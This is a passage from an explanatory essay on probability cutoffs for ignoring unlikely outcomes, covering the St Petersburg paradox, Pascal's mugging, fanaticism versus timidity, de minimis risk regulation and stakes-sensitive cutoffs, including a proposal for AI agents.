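# Context-sensitive cutoffs for ignoring unlikely outcomes, and whether they keep an agent's preferences stable over time

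## What does it mean to ignore an unlikely outcome, and why would anyone do it?

A probability cutoff is the probability below which an agent (whoever is choosing) ignores an outcome. Someone with a cutoff of one in a million treats a one-in-two-million chance of death, or of a fortune, as if it were zero. Mathematicians proposed such cutoffs in the eighteenth century to explain why sensible people turn down certain gambles whose expected value is infinite, and philosophers have since revived the idea. Most proposals fix the cutoff, but a context-sensitive cutoff varies with the situation, for instance with the size of the stakes or the options available. With either kind, the agent makes one choice after another while the probabilities change, and it is an open question whether such an agent can keep to its own plans.

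### Expected utility and long shots

Decision theorists describe an option as a prospect: its possible outcomes, with a probability for each. They also give every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how good or preferable it is compared with the alternatives. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(X) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

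On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the prospect with the highest expected utility. An introductory essay, *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If each life counts for one unit of utility, A's expected utility is 1 and B's is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. The theory therefore rates B ten times higher than A, even though B has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

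Many people can accept that much. But nothing in the formula stops the same trade from going a great deal further, and the oldest example of how far it goes is a game of chance. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed it in 1713 with a die, and Gabriel Cramer of Geneva later simplified it. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 1 crown, on the second 2, on the third 4, and the prize keeps doubling. The expected payout is

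½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which has no limit. Anyone who maximises expected money should therefore pay any price to play, and yet, as both men agreed, no sensible person would give even 20 crowns. The puzzle became the St Petersburg game because Nicolaus's cousin Daniel, a member of the academy in that city, published it, according to Utah State University's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

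Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered the St. Petersburg paradox by arguing that extra money matters less the more one has. Cramer calculated that the game is worth 13 crowns if sums beyond 2²⁴ crowns (about 17 million) bring no further pleasure. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Kosonen (2022) points out that this answer does not obviously work for goods other than money. If the prize is days of life, for example, the paradox may well return. One can insist that utility has an upper limit whatever the good, but this implies that saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than almost certainly saving any larger number, which Kosonen also finds troubling.

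The second famous case, Pascal's mugging, needs no infinite series. Nick Bostrom published it in 2009, after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to repay it by magic with a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Suppose the victim thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 1,000 happy days, which is worth far more than the money. Being more sceptical doesn't help the victim, because the mugger can always raise the promise to compensate, as long as utility has no upper limit and the victim gives him some chance of telling the truth.

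Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism. It holds that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a given sure good if the outcome is good enough. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) uses the word "recklessness" instead and shows how hard it is to avoid. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of living at all is below one in 10²¹.

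One way off this slope is to refuse, at some point, a slightly lower chance of a bigger prize, no matter how big the prize is. This is called timidity, and it also looks odd. The only other way off is to give up transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A above B, and B above C, to rank A above C as well.

### Counting small chances as nothing

A cutoff is one way of being timid. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested one in a letter of 1714, writing that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", whatever they might pay (translated by Richard Pulskamp in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). In 1728 he tried to calculate the cutoff. He reasoned that a man of good sense refuses to pay 20 crowns to play because he feels certain of winning less than that. The first prize above 20 is 32, and the chance of winning 32 or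 more is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, so this man treats a chance of 1/32 as nil. If we ignore every prize whose own probability is 1/32 or less, the four that remain are worth ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + 1/16 × 8 = 2 crowns.

Bernoulli admitted that the boundary has no precise location, and that there is no more reason to treat a chance of 1/100 as zero than a chance of 1/99. Cramer agreed, and thought his own solution was better for that reason. He could ask himself how much wealth he would care about, but he could never say at what point a probability starts to count as zero.

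The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed a cutoff in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated as *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a risk that reasonable people disregard, and chose sudden death. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next day. Since such a man does not fear dying within 24 hours, Buffon concluded that any hope or fear with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count for nothing. It followed that nobody should hope to win a lottery with one prize and ten thousand losing tickets. If a man bought a ticket every day, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

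Daniel Bernoulli liked Buffon's method but doubted the figure. The mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear death, so he suggested 1 in 100,000. Buffon accepted the point about the tables but replied that the difference changed none of his main conclusions. He also faced a better objection, that a careful man who takes in a friend's deposit writes a note of it the same day in case he dies. Buffon answered that the man acts out of honesty towards his friend, not fear of death. This answer does not really work, because honesty requires a note that day only if the chance of dying that night is worth taking into account.

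Condorcet also took his cutoff, 1 in 144,768, from mortality figures. According to Kosonen, it was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day and a 37-year-old man's, and Condorcet's reasoning was that nobody worries about that difference.

The main recent defender of ignoring unlikely outcomes is Monton (2019). In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he objects that in cases like the mugging, people who maximise expected utility will needlessly and very probably end up poor and close to death. As Kosonen explains Monton's view, each person has only one life, and the standard theory does not take seriously enough how that life actually goes. Monton would ignore the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty or so times in a row. This puts his cutoff at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, some 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, though he thinks each person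 may choose a different one within reason.

Other reasons for rounding down are more modest. The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that an agent may ignore tiny probabilities but need not, because decision-making is a practical activity and cannot be required to be infinitely precise. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that evidence is seldom fine-grained enough to give a very unlikely event a definite probability. This argument would not apply where the chance is known exactly, as with a coin or a lottery.

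None of these reasons tells us where to draw the line between absurd gambles and acceptable ones. Suppose the dying person in Beckstead and Thomas's example ignores chances below one in a million. That person accepts 13,808 of the devil's swaps and refuses the next, because 0.999¹³⁸⁰⁸ is just above one in a million and 0.999¹³⁸⁰⁹ is just below it. They are still almost certain to die. Kosonen raises the same objection to Monton's cutoff, arguing that a chance just above it can still outweigh any sure good, which is hardly less objectionable than letting a chance just below it do so. A vague cutoff reduces the problem a little, and one that varies from case to case might too.

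### Outcomes, states or tails

"Ignore what is unlikely" is also ambiguous, and its readings give different answers. For example, suppose an urn holds 1 gold ball, 49 red and 50 black. Gold pays $1,000, red pays $20 and black pays nothing. Dollars stand in for utility, and the cutoff is 2%. If nothing is ignored, a draw is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.49 × 20 = $19.80.

On the simplest version of the rule the agent ignores unlikely *outcomes*. The $1,000 prize has a probability of 1%, so it goes. The probabilities that remain, 0.49 and 0.50, add up to only 0.99, and the agent rescales them by dividing each by 0.99. A draw is now worth (0.49 ÷ 0.99) × 20, or about $9.90. (Bernoulli skipped this step. His four surviving probabilities sum to 15/16, and rescaling would have raised his answer from 2 crowns to about 2.13.)

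An agent can instead ignore unlikely *states* of the world, meaning ways things might turn out, such as "the ball is gold". In this urn, that gives the same result. But if gold pays $20, the same as red, the outcome "$20" has a probability of 50%, so an agent who ignores unlikely outcomes ignores nothing and values the draw at $10. The state "gold" still has a probability of 1%, so an agent who ignores unlikely states leaves it out and again values the draw at $9.90. If that agent describes gold and red together as "a winning ball", however, nothing falls below the cutoff. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, says that one of the main drawbacks of ignoring states is that the agent's choices depend on how someone describes the world.

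The remaining version *trims the tails*. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best and removes probability equal to the cutoff from each end. In the original urn, the top 2% is the gold ball and one red ball, and the bottom 2% is two black balls. That leaves 48 red and 48 black balls, which give an even chance of $20 and so a value of $10.

Ignoring every outcome whose probability is below a cutoff can leave an agent with nothing to evaluate. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game in which a player receives a whole number of dollars, chosen at random from −1 up to some large N. The game is obviously worth playing, but if N is large enough, every result falls below the cutoff and is ignored. Kosonen considers lowering the cutoff in such cases until some outcomes remain, which already makes the cutoff depend on the prospect. Trimming avoids the problem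 without changing the cutoff. With N = 998 and a 2% cutoff, the agent drops the 20 worst and the 20 best of the 1,000 results, and the average stays at $498.50.

The more serious charge concerns dominance, the principle that an option at least as good in every state, and better in some possible state, should be preferred. Compare a very small chance of $1,000,000 with no chance of anything. An agent who ignores the small chance sees two identical prospects and is indifferent. One can patch this by bringing the full expected utilities back in to break ties, but Kosonen has a case that gets past the patch. The cutoff is 3%, set high to keep the numbers simple:

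| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B matches A everywhere except in state 2, where it pays $90 more. A offers $100 with a probability of 0.01, which is below the cutoff, so the agent ignores that prize and values A at (0.50 ÷ 0.99) × 10, or about 5.05. B offers $100 with a probability of 0.02, which is also below the cutoff, so the agent values B at (0.49 ÷ 0.98) × 10 = 5. The agent therefore prefers A, even though A never pays more than B. Raising the state 2 prize from $10 to $100 made the agent ignore an outcome it would otherwise have counted. The tie-breaker doesn't apply, because the two values differ.

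Trimming correctly ranks B above A. Cutting 3% from the top removes the $100 prize from both prospects, along with 0.02 of the probability of $10 from A and 0.01 from B, which leaves each with a 0.48 probability of $10. Cutting 3% from the bottom removes 0.03 of the probability of nothing from each. Each is then worth (0.48 ÷ 0.94) × 10, or about 5.1. This time the prospects tie, and B is preferred because its full expected utility is 6.9, compared with 6 for A.

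An agent who ignores states also gets this case right, by dropping states 2 and 3 from both prospects and then breaking the tie. But Kosonen finds that every method she examines for dividing up the states violates dominance, or a closely related principle, in some other case. Trimming does best in these comparisons, although it does not always protect the victim of the mugging. If the victim already has a fair chance of an equally vast reward from another source, such as heaven, the mugger's prize falls in the middle of the ranking, where trimming does not remove it.

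### More than one choice

All of these tests involve a single menu, the set of options available at one moment. Most of the difficulties for cutoffs arise when one menu follows another. Decision theorists draw such problems as a decision tree, with a node wherever the agent chooses or a chance event occurs, and branches leading to the final outcomes.

A money pump is the classic way to show that something is wrong with a set of preferences. It is a series of offers that the agent's own preferences lead it to accept, and that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. A dean has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays so much more, and gives the dean $20 to switch. But an associate professorship at $5,500 has more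 prestige for only slightly less money, so the academic pays another $20 to switch again. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and pays a third $20 to return to it. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer. The fault is that these preferences form a cycle: full over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full.

This academic treats each offer as if it were the last. An academic who knows the dean's whole scheme can do better by backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and treating it as fixed when making the earlier ones. At the third offer, the academic would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second offer means ending up back there $60 poorer. The academic would rather stay an assistant professor, and so sensibly accepts the first offer and refuses the second,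 ending up $20 poorer in a post they like better than the original one. Gustafsson concedes that an agent with foresight can avoid this pump. He insists that a convincing pump must work on an agent who knows in advance everything that is coming, and he constructs others that do.

Dynamic inconsistency is a related failing. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when it prefers a plan at the start and later prefers to depart from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. An example is a guest who resolves before a party to stop at two drinks and then wants a third, although the party goes just as he foresaw. A driver who changes route on hearing that a bridge has closed is not inconsistent, because the closure was unexpected. A coin toss that the plan allowed for does not count as unexpected, whichever way it lands.

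Whether cutoffs lead to this kind of trouble depends largely on Independence, one of the axioms from which expected utility theory follows. Under Independence, an agent who prefers one prospect to another still prefers it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should also prefer a 10% chance of Rome to a 10% chance of Oslo, if they get the same book token otherwise. But mixing lowers the probability of each original outcome. If the trip to Rome carries a 5% risk of illness, the mixture carries a 0.5% risk, so an agent with a 1% cutoff considers the illness when comparing the trips but ignores it when comparing the mixtures. Kosonen shows that even the tail-trimming rule violates Independence in this way, and that the violation exposes the agent to a money pump.

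## Why might the cutoff differ from one situation to another?

If the cutoff is the same in every situation, it has to be a particular number, and any number is hard to defend against one close to it. This was Kosonen's objection to Monton. Lowering the cutoff doesn't answer this objection, because there will always be bets with probabilities just above the new cutoff.

A cutoff also leads to odd comparisons. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance of creating one life, if the first chance were a trillionth of a percent below the cutoff and the second a trillionth of a percent above it. Hayley Clatterbuck gives a simpler example in the Rethink Priorities essay on rounding down. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and an agent can have one of two free missile launchers. It prefers a 50% chance of success to 49%, and 1 in 100,000 to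 1 in 200,000. But if its cutoff is 1 in 100 million, it doesn't care whether the chance is 1 in a billion or 1 in 2 billion. The agent could use the ignored probabilities to break the tie, but Clatterbuck asks why it should then ignore them the rest of the time.

One reply is that the cutoff is vague, just as there is no exact height at which a hill becomes a mountain, though some things are clearly mountains. Lewis ("Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", 2023) thinks a 1 in 100 chance is definitely too high to dismiss and a 1 in 10 billion chance is low enough, and he suggests one in a million as a very conservative cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas, who credit the idea of a vague cutoff to the philosopher Martin Peterson, allow that it might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

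Vagueness explains why nobody can give a number for the cutoff, but it doesn't make the rule less strange for chances clearly above or below it. On Lewis's figures, the rule would still favor a 1 in 100 chance of saving one life over a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. The agent also has to decide whether to count a chance that falls in the vague region. If it counts a chance of one in a million today and ignores the same chance tomorrow, its cutoff has in practice moved.

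The other reply is to give up the single number and let the cutoff depend on something that could explain its value.

### The decision or the person

Nicholas Smith's cutoff can differ from one decision to the next. In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), Smith was trying to put a value on the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game. Gains and losses alternate in the Pasadena game so that its expected utility has no definite value. His principle is that for any prospect facing any agent, there is some probability above zero such that the agent can ignore every less likely outcome and still decide rationally. Just as everyone has a birthday but not on the same day, Smith claims that each decision has a negligible probability, not that one probability is negligible in all of them.

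According to Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint about AI agents, Smith also requires the cutoff to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. This prevents a problem in Pruss's game, where a fixed cutoff could exclude every outcome and leave nothing to evaluate. If the game has 1,000 equally likely outcomes, the cutoff can be at most 1 in 1,000.

Smith tries to justify context-sensitive cutoffs by appealing to the limited precision of practical activities. If a plan specifies a board 10.5 cm wide, a board 2 mm wider will do just as well. Clatterbuck worries that the comparison assumes what it is supposed to show. A builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the fixings hold equally well, and Smith needs a similar reason why a small probability makes no difference to a decision.

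The principle is also weaker than it looks. A prospect with a finite number of outcomes has a least likely one, and a cutoff below that outcome's probability satisfies the principle while ignoring nothing. So the principle requires an agent to ignore some outcomes only in games like St Petersburg, whose outcomes get less and less likely without end. It also doesn't specify how high the cutoff may go, which the victim of Pascal's mugging needs to know.

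Monton lets each person choose a cutoff. He finds his own by asking what he would pay to play the St Petersburg game, and his answer, as Clatterbuck explains, is $50. In the version he uses, the first prize is $2, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, and so on). Paying $50 therefore means counting the first fifty lengths and ignoring the rest, which puts the cutoff between 1 in 2⁵⁰ and 1 in 2⁵¹. Bernoulli worked backwards from 20 crowns to a cutoff in much the same way.

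The cutoff inferred this way is very sensitive to the price. Someone who would pay at most $20 has a cutoff between 1 in 2²⁰ and 1 in 2²¹, or roughly one in a million. A $30 difference in the price changes the cutoff by a factor of about a billion (2³⁰), and few people could say with much confidence whether they would pay $20 or $50.

Monton thinks the cutoff can vary from person to person, but that each person should keep the same one in every context. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he ignores very small probabilities regardless of the utilities at stake. He does make some allowance for circumstances, though. For example, a donor who must spend a large sum quickly or lose it might be justified in acting on probabilities too shaky to rely on otherwise, because that is probably better than doing nothing.

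### The number of people at risk

The French mathematician Émile Borel set a different cutoff for each scale on which an event might matter. According to TalkOrigins, a website about the evolution debate, he started from the fact that traffic accidents killed about one person in a million in Paris before the Second World War, and concluded that a probability of 10⁻⁶ is negligible on a human scale. For the terrestrial scale, he multiplied this by 10⁻⁹, or roughly one divided by the population of the world, to get 10⁻¹⁵. He then considered a cosmic scale, for questions such as whether Newton's mechanics could be wrong.

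Borel's first two figures are in effect the same cutoff, applied first to the chance that something happens to a particular person and then to the chance that it happens to anybody. If a billion people each face a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of something, the chance that it happens to any of them is about 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁶.

Regulators also use more than one cutoff. They call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to bother with, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) collects examples from the United States. Some of the cutoffs apply to a lifetime and others to a year, so the last column of the table converts them all to a 70-year basis.

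| Hazard | Cutoff | Chance over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer from an air pollutant (most exposed person) | 1 in 1,000,000 per lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cancer from a food additive (heavy consumer) | 1 in 1,000,000 per lifetime | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Cancer from a workplace chemical (whole working life) | about 1 in 1,000 per lifetime | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Prompt death from a nuclear reactor accident (average neighbour) | 1 in 2,000,000 per year | about 1 in 29,000 |
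| Earthquake stronger than the building code allows for | 1 in 475 per year | about 1 in 7 |
| Flood higher than many levees can hold | 1 in 100 per year | about 1 in 2 |

The reactor figure looks stricter than the one for air pollution but is 35 times looser over a lifetime. The range across the table is enormous, and only some of it arises because the last two rows give the chance of the event rather than of a death. For chemicals that cause harm other than cancer, regulators often set no numerical probability cutoff. Instead, they find the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals and typically divide it by 100. Toxicologists say this gives a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which is a vague cutoff in routine use.

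Adler doesn't think these cutoffs have a basis in moral theory. Perfectly rational officials who wanted the best expected result would work out how good a policy is if the accident happens and if it doesn't, and weight each figure by its probability. As the accident becomes less likely, its weight shrinks smoothly, with no threshold below which officials would ignore it. But Adler allows that real officials have limited time. For example, a scientist can draw infinitely many curves relating dose to harm and has to leave most of them out. Cutoffs may therefore be useful shortcuts, but when Adler wrote, nobody had worked out which shortcuts are worth taking.

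The size of the population explains some of the variation. Whipple (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, reports that decisions about carcinogens follow clear patterns when both the level of risk and the number of people exposed are considered. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* likewise recommends weighing both. Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a one in a million chance of fatal cancer. If it reaches 300 people near a factory, the expected number of deaths is 0.0003. If it is in food that 300 million people eat, the expected number is 300. An official who looks only at the risk to each individual would ignore both cases. In the second case somebody is practically certain to die, and Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that cutoffs can lead people to ignore even a person's sure death.

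### The harm and the evidence

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before all the evidence is in. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, divide it into a damage condition, an evidence condition and a remedy that applies when both are met. They then ask whether the evidence required should depend on the damage. Suppose there is some evidence that an experimental reactor will melt down. If a meltdown would kill ten people, officials might reasonably wait to learn more, but if it would kill ten billion, they should act on weaker evidence. A principle with one fixed standard would require the same evidence in both cases.

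Letting the standard fall as the harm grows solves this, and is much like using a cutoff that depends on the stakes. But someone has to judge how bad the harm is, and a developer and an environmental group will disagree. Carter and Peterson argue that there is no satisfactory way to choose between them. Giving all interests equal weight doesn't help, they say, because the two sides are so entrenched that the average will barely respond to the actual damage. The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replies that any rule that weighs losses needs someone to decide whose losses count, and that making this decision is the role of politics. Carter and Peterson answer that they cannot state their principle properly until someone has decided, because the decision also settles how much evidence is enough. The difficulty is much less serious for a single agent, whose own utilities settle how bad each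 outcome is.

Under a precautionary principle, weak evidence does not justify ignoring a grave harm. The epistemic defence of rounding down starts from nearly the opposite idea, that weak evidence is the best justification for ignoring an unlikely outcome. Clatterbuck defends ignoring chances like that of Pascal's mugger paying up, where the victim has no model of the world in which one mugger in a billion is honest and merely cannot rule out being paid. She leaves open whether one may ever ignore a small chance that is known exactly, as in an honest casino.

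Clatterbuck's argument uses an example from Monton. A mugger offers $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet with $1 in it, and the victim thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that the mugger is honest. But a victim who refuses might meet a second mugger who offers $2 billion. It is better to keep the wallet if the chance of getting that money is above 1 in 2 billion, and better to hand it over if the chance is lower. The victim's evidence can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 2 billion from one of 1 in 3 billion, so Clatterbuck concludes that the victim may treat both as zero.

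On this view, the cutoff is wherever the evidence stops being good enough to tell one probability from another. It would be very low in particle physics, where measurements are precise, and much higher for guesses about the next century. This is a better reason for a cutoff than Buffon's or Condorcet's mortality tables, but Clatterbuck concedes that it is incomplete. If someone is 75% confident that the chance of a second mugger is above 1 in 2 billion, deciding whether that is uncertain enough to round down seems to require another arbitrary number.

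A bigger problem appears when she returns to the asteroid. Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Firing it is worthwhile if the chance is greater than the cost divided by the benefit, and that figure lies somewhere in the range. Clatterbuck thinks rounding down would be reckless here. She would act on one of the higher figures, because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than losing the Earth. (She is happier to round down when there are grave dangers on every side, such as a terrorist stealing the missile to steer the asteroid towards us.)

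This seems to be the right answer, but it has little to do with the quality of the evidence. On her account, two agents with equally poor evidence should behave differently because one has more to lose. Higher stakes don't make the asteroid any more likely to be hit. The epistemic defence therefore makes the cutoff depend partly on the stakes, as the precautionary principle does, and that dependence also needs a justification.

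Clatterbuck also accepts that an agent may have to bring back a possibility it has ignored. Suppose the agent assigns zero probability to some state of the world, and later has to compare it with another state that the evidence shows is even less likely. If both have zero probability, the agent can't compare how likely they are, so Clatterbuck suggests that it might want to "un-zero" the first one. It might do the same if the stakes change.

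This flexibility could harm the agent. Barrington points out that agents who exclude a state will refuse any bet on it. An agent might turn down a cheap bet on Monday because it is ignoring the state in which the bet pays, then restore that state on Tuesday to make another decision. It may now want the bet it refused, though it has learned nothing about how likely the state is.

### The agent's own reliability

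Razdan proposes that an AI system estimate the probability that its reasoning or perception is seriously defective, whether from faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception, and ignore any hypothesis less likely than that. For a well-designed system, this cutoff might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Razdan chooses this cutoff because evidence is of little use to a system that cannot process it properly. The argument is that a malfunction will always explain apparent evidence for a hypothesis below the cutoff better than the hypothesis does, so no amount of data can make the hypothesis more probable than a malfunction. A committee of independent systems can use a lower cutoff, because most of its members are very unlikely to fail at once.

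This argument fails in an ordinary lottery, so it does not remove one source of instability, which is that a probability below the cutoff can later rise above it. Suppose there are a billion tickets, and the system has a 1 in 100 million chance of malfunctioning. It reads that ticket 483,201,977 has won. Before the draw, the chance of this was 1 in a billion, which is below the cutoff. But a faulty system might have read any number, so the chance that it was faulty and read this one is about 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁷. The chance that the ticket won and the system read it correctly is about 10⁻⁹, which is 100 million times greater, so the system should believe what it read.

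Razdan's argument works better against muggers. A liar would make the same promise as an honest magician, so hearing the promise is no reason to think the mugger is more likely to be honest than lying.

Razdan calls the resulting agents "unexploitable", but argues this only for offers like the mugger's, and it holds for those only if the mugger's chance of being honest is below the cutoff. A system with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ that gives the mugger a chance of 10⁻⁹ will still pay if the promised reward is big enough and utility has no upper limit. (Razdan recommends a limit as an optional second defence.) Razdan also promises guidance on choosing context-sensitive cutoffs that keep preferences stable, but leaves sequences of decisions to future work. The advice to use "stricter" cutoffs when the stakes are high is ambiguous, because a higher cutoff gives more protection against muggers while a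 lower one gives more protection against unlikely disasters.

These proposals differ in what moves the cutoff, and in whether it can move from one of an agent's decisions to the next:

| Proposal | What the cutoff depends on | Can it change between one agent's decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | The decision and the prospect | Yes |
| Monton | The person | No, though he makes some allowance for urgent choices |
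| Borel | The scale: one person, the world or the cosmos | Yes, if the scale changes |
| US regulators, as Adler and Whipple describe them | The hazard, the person exposed and the size of the population | Yes, from one hazard to another |
| Precautionary principles, as Carter and Peterson describe them | How bad the harm would be | Yes, as the stakes change |
| Epistemic defence, from Rethink Priorities | The quality of the evidence and the cost of being wrong | Yes, as either one changes |
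| Razdan | The agent's estimated chance of malfunctioning | Yes, if the estimate or the setting changes |

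## How can a cutoff depend on the size of the stakes?

Many of these proposals let the cutoff depend on the stakes. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate why with a lifetime risk of death of one in a trillion, which Martin Peterson thought nobody would doubt is negligible. It may well be negligible for one person, but if 10²⁰ people each face it, about 100 million of them will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that no single limit, sharp or vague, can be right in every context.

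A stakes-sensitive cutoff can be written as a function t(U), where U is the utility of the prize. Suppose a gamble pays U with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is at least t(U), the agent values the gamble at its expected utility, pU. If p is lower, the agent ignores the prize and values the gamble at zero.

### Rising, falling and levelling off

Someone who distrusts big promises might want the cutoff to rise with the prize. Suppose it is 0.05% for a prize of 100 and 0.5% for a prize of 10,000. The agent then values a 0.1% chance of 100 at 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. A 0.1% chance of 10,000 has an expected utility of 10, but the agent values it at zero because it falls below the cutoff. The agent would therefore accept a small loss to have the prize cut from 10,000 to 100.

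If a larger prize has even a slightly higher cutoff than a smaller one, there are probabilities between the two cutoffs at which the smaller prize counts and the larger one doesn't. The agent then violates dominance, and a tie-breaker can't help because the two values differ. Distrusting big promises is reasonable, but if a promise of 10,000 is less believable than a promise of 100, the agent should give it a lower probability p rather than raise the cutoff.

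If the cutoff falls towards zero as the prize grows, fanaticism returns, at least when utility has no upper limit. For any sure good and any chance p, however small, a prize with a large enough utility U brings the cutoff below p and makes pU greater than the value of the sure good.

Making the cutoff fall slowly doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging. Suppose the cutoff starts at 1% for a prize of 1 and halves each time the prize becomes 1,000 times bigger. A victim who thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance of being paid ignores the offer until the cutoff has halved 44 times. That happens when the prize reaches 10¹³², and the mugger can simply promise that much.

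The remaining possibility is a cutoff that never rises as the stakes grow and levels off above zero. An example is t(U) = 0.000001 + 0.01/U, where U is the number of lives saved. This cutoff is about 1% for one life and 1.01 in a million for a million lives, and it never falls to one in a million. A bigger prize can't make a gamble worse, because a probability that was above the cutoff stays above it. The agent also ignores any chance below one in a million, however large the promised prize.

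But this agent is timid at that level. It values a 1.01 in a million chance of saving a million lives at 1.01 lives, and a 0.99 in a million chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives at nothing. A fixed cutoff of one in a million would be a little worse, because the agent would prefer even a 1.01 in a million chance of saving one life to a 0.99 in a million chance of saving 10⁸⁰.

*In Defense of Timidity*, an essay about whether donors should give priority to the distant future, proposes a cutoff that is normally one in a trillion, but that the agent may lower as far as one in a quadrillion or raise as far as one in a billion. This flexibility is meant to answer an objection from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Suppose one prospect offers something trivial, like avoiding a mosquito bite, with a probability exactly at the cutoff, and another offers a payoff of 10¹⁰⁰ with a probability very slightly below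 it. A fixed cutoff would make the agent ignore the second prospect, but under the essay's proposal the agent can lower the cutoff a little and choose it.

The essay accepts that a counted chance of saving one life beats a chance of saving humanity that is below the whole range, and considers this a reasonable kind of timidity. That is harder to accept when the two chances are close together. If a chance of a huge prize is just above one in a quadrillion and a chance of a vastly bigger prize is just below it, the agent can lower the cutoff far enough to count the first but not the second. Wilkinson's objection therefore applies again at the bottom of the range.

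Another way to make the cutoff less abrupt is to discount probabilities more and more as they approach it, so that a chance just above the cutoff is worth almost nothing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, credits Monton with this idea and defends it. This removes the sudden jump in how much the agent would pay for a long shot, but the essay acknowledges that the agent still prefers any prospect above the cutoff to any prospect below it.

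### Why the agent has to be reckless or timid

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects must be reckless (their word for fanatical), timid or non-transitive. A theory is timid only if, however small a decrease in probability must be to count as "slight" (1%, 0.1% or even less), there is some prize, and some chance of getting it, for which no larger prize makes up for a slight decrease in that chance.

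If a theory is not timid, there is some small decrease in probability, say 0.1%, that a big enough prize always makes up for. An agent can then start with any sure good and make a series of trades, each for a slightly lower chance of a prize big enough to make up for the decrease. Each prospect is better than the one before, and enough trades can lower the chance to any probability above zero. If transitivity holds, the final prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

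Under Beckstead and Thomas's definition, the permitted decreases can't become so small near some level that the trades approach it without ever passing it. Once the chance is close enough to the level, one slight decrease takes it there and another takes it below.

An agent who uses t(U) gives every gamble a number and prefers the higher one, so its preferences are transitive. It must therefore be reckless or timid. It is timid if the cutoff stays above some positive level once prizes are large enough, and reckless otherwise. If the cutoff rises at any point as prizes grow, the agent also violates dominance. Preferences can be non-transitive only if the value of a gamble depends on what the agent compares it with, as it may when the agent measures the stakes across a whole menu.

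Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is worse than it first appears. They imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone changes the mechanism so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. The new raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. When the raffle wins, the new version almost always saves ten times as many lives as the old one, and at worst it saves one fewer.

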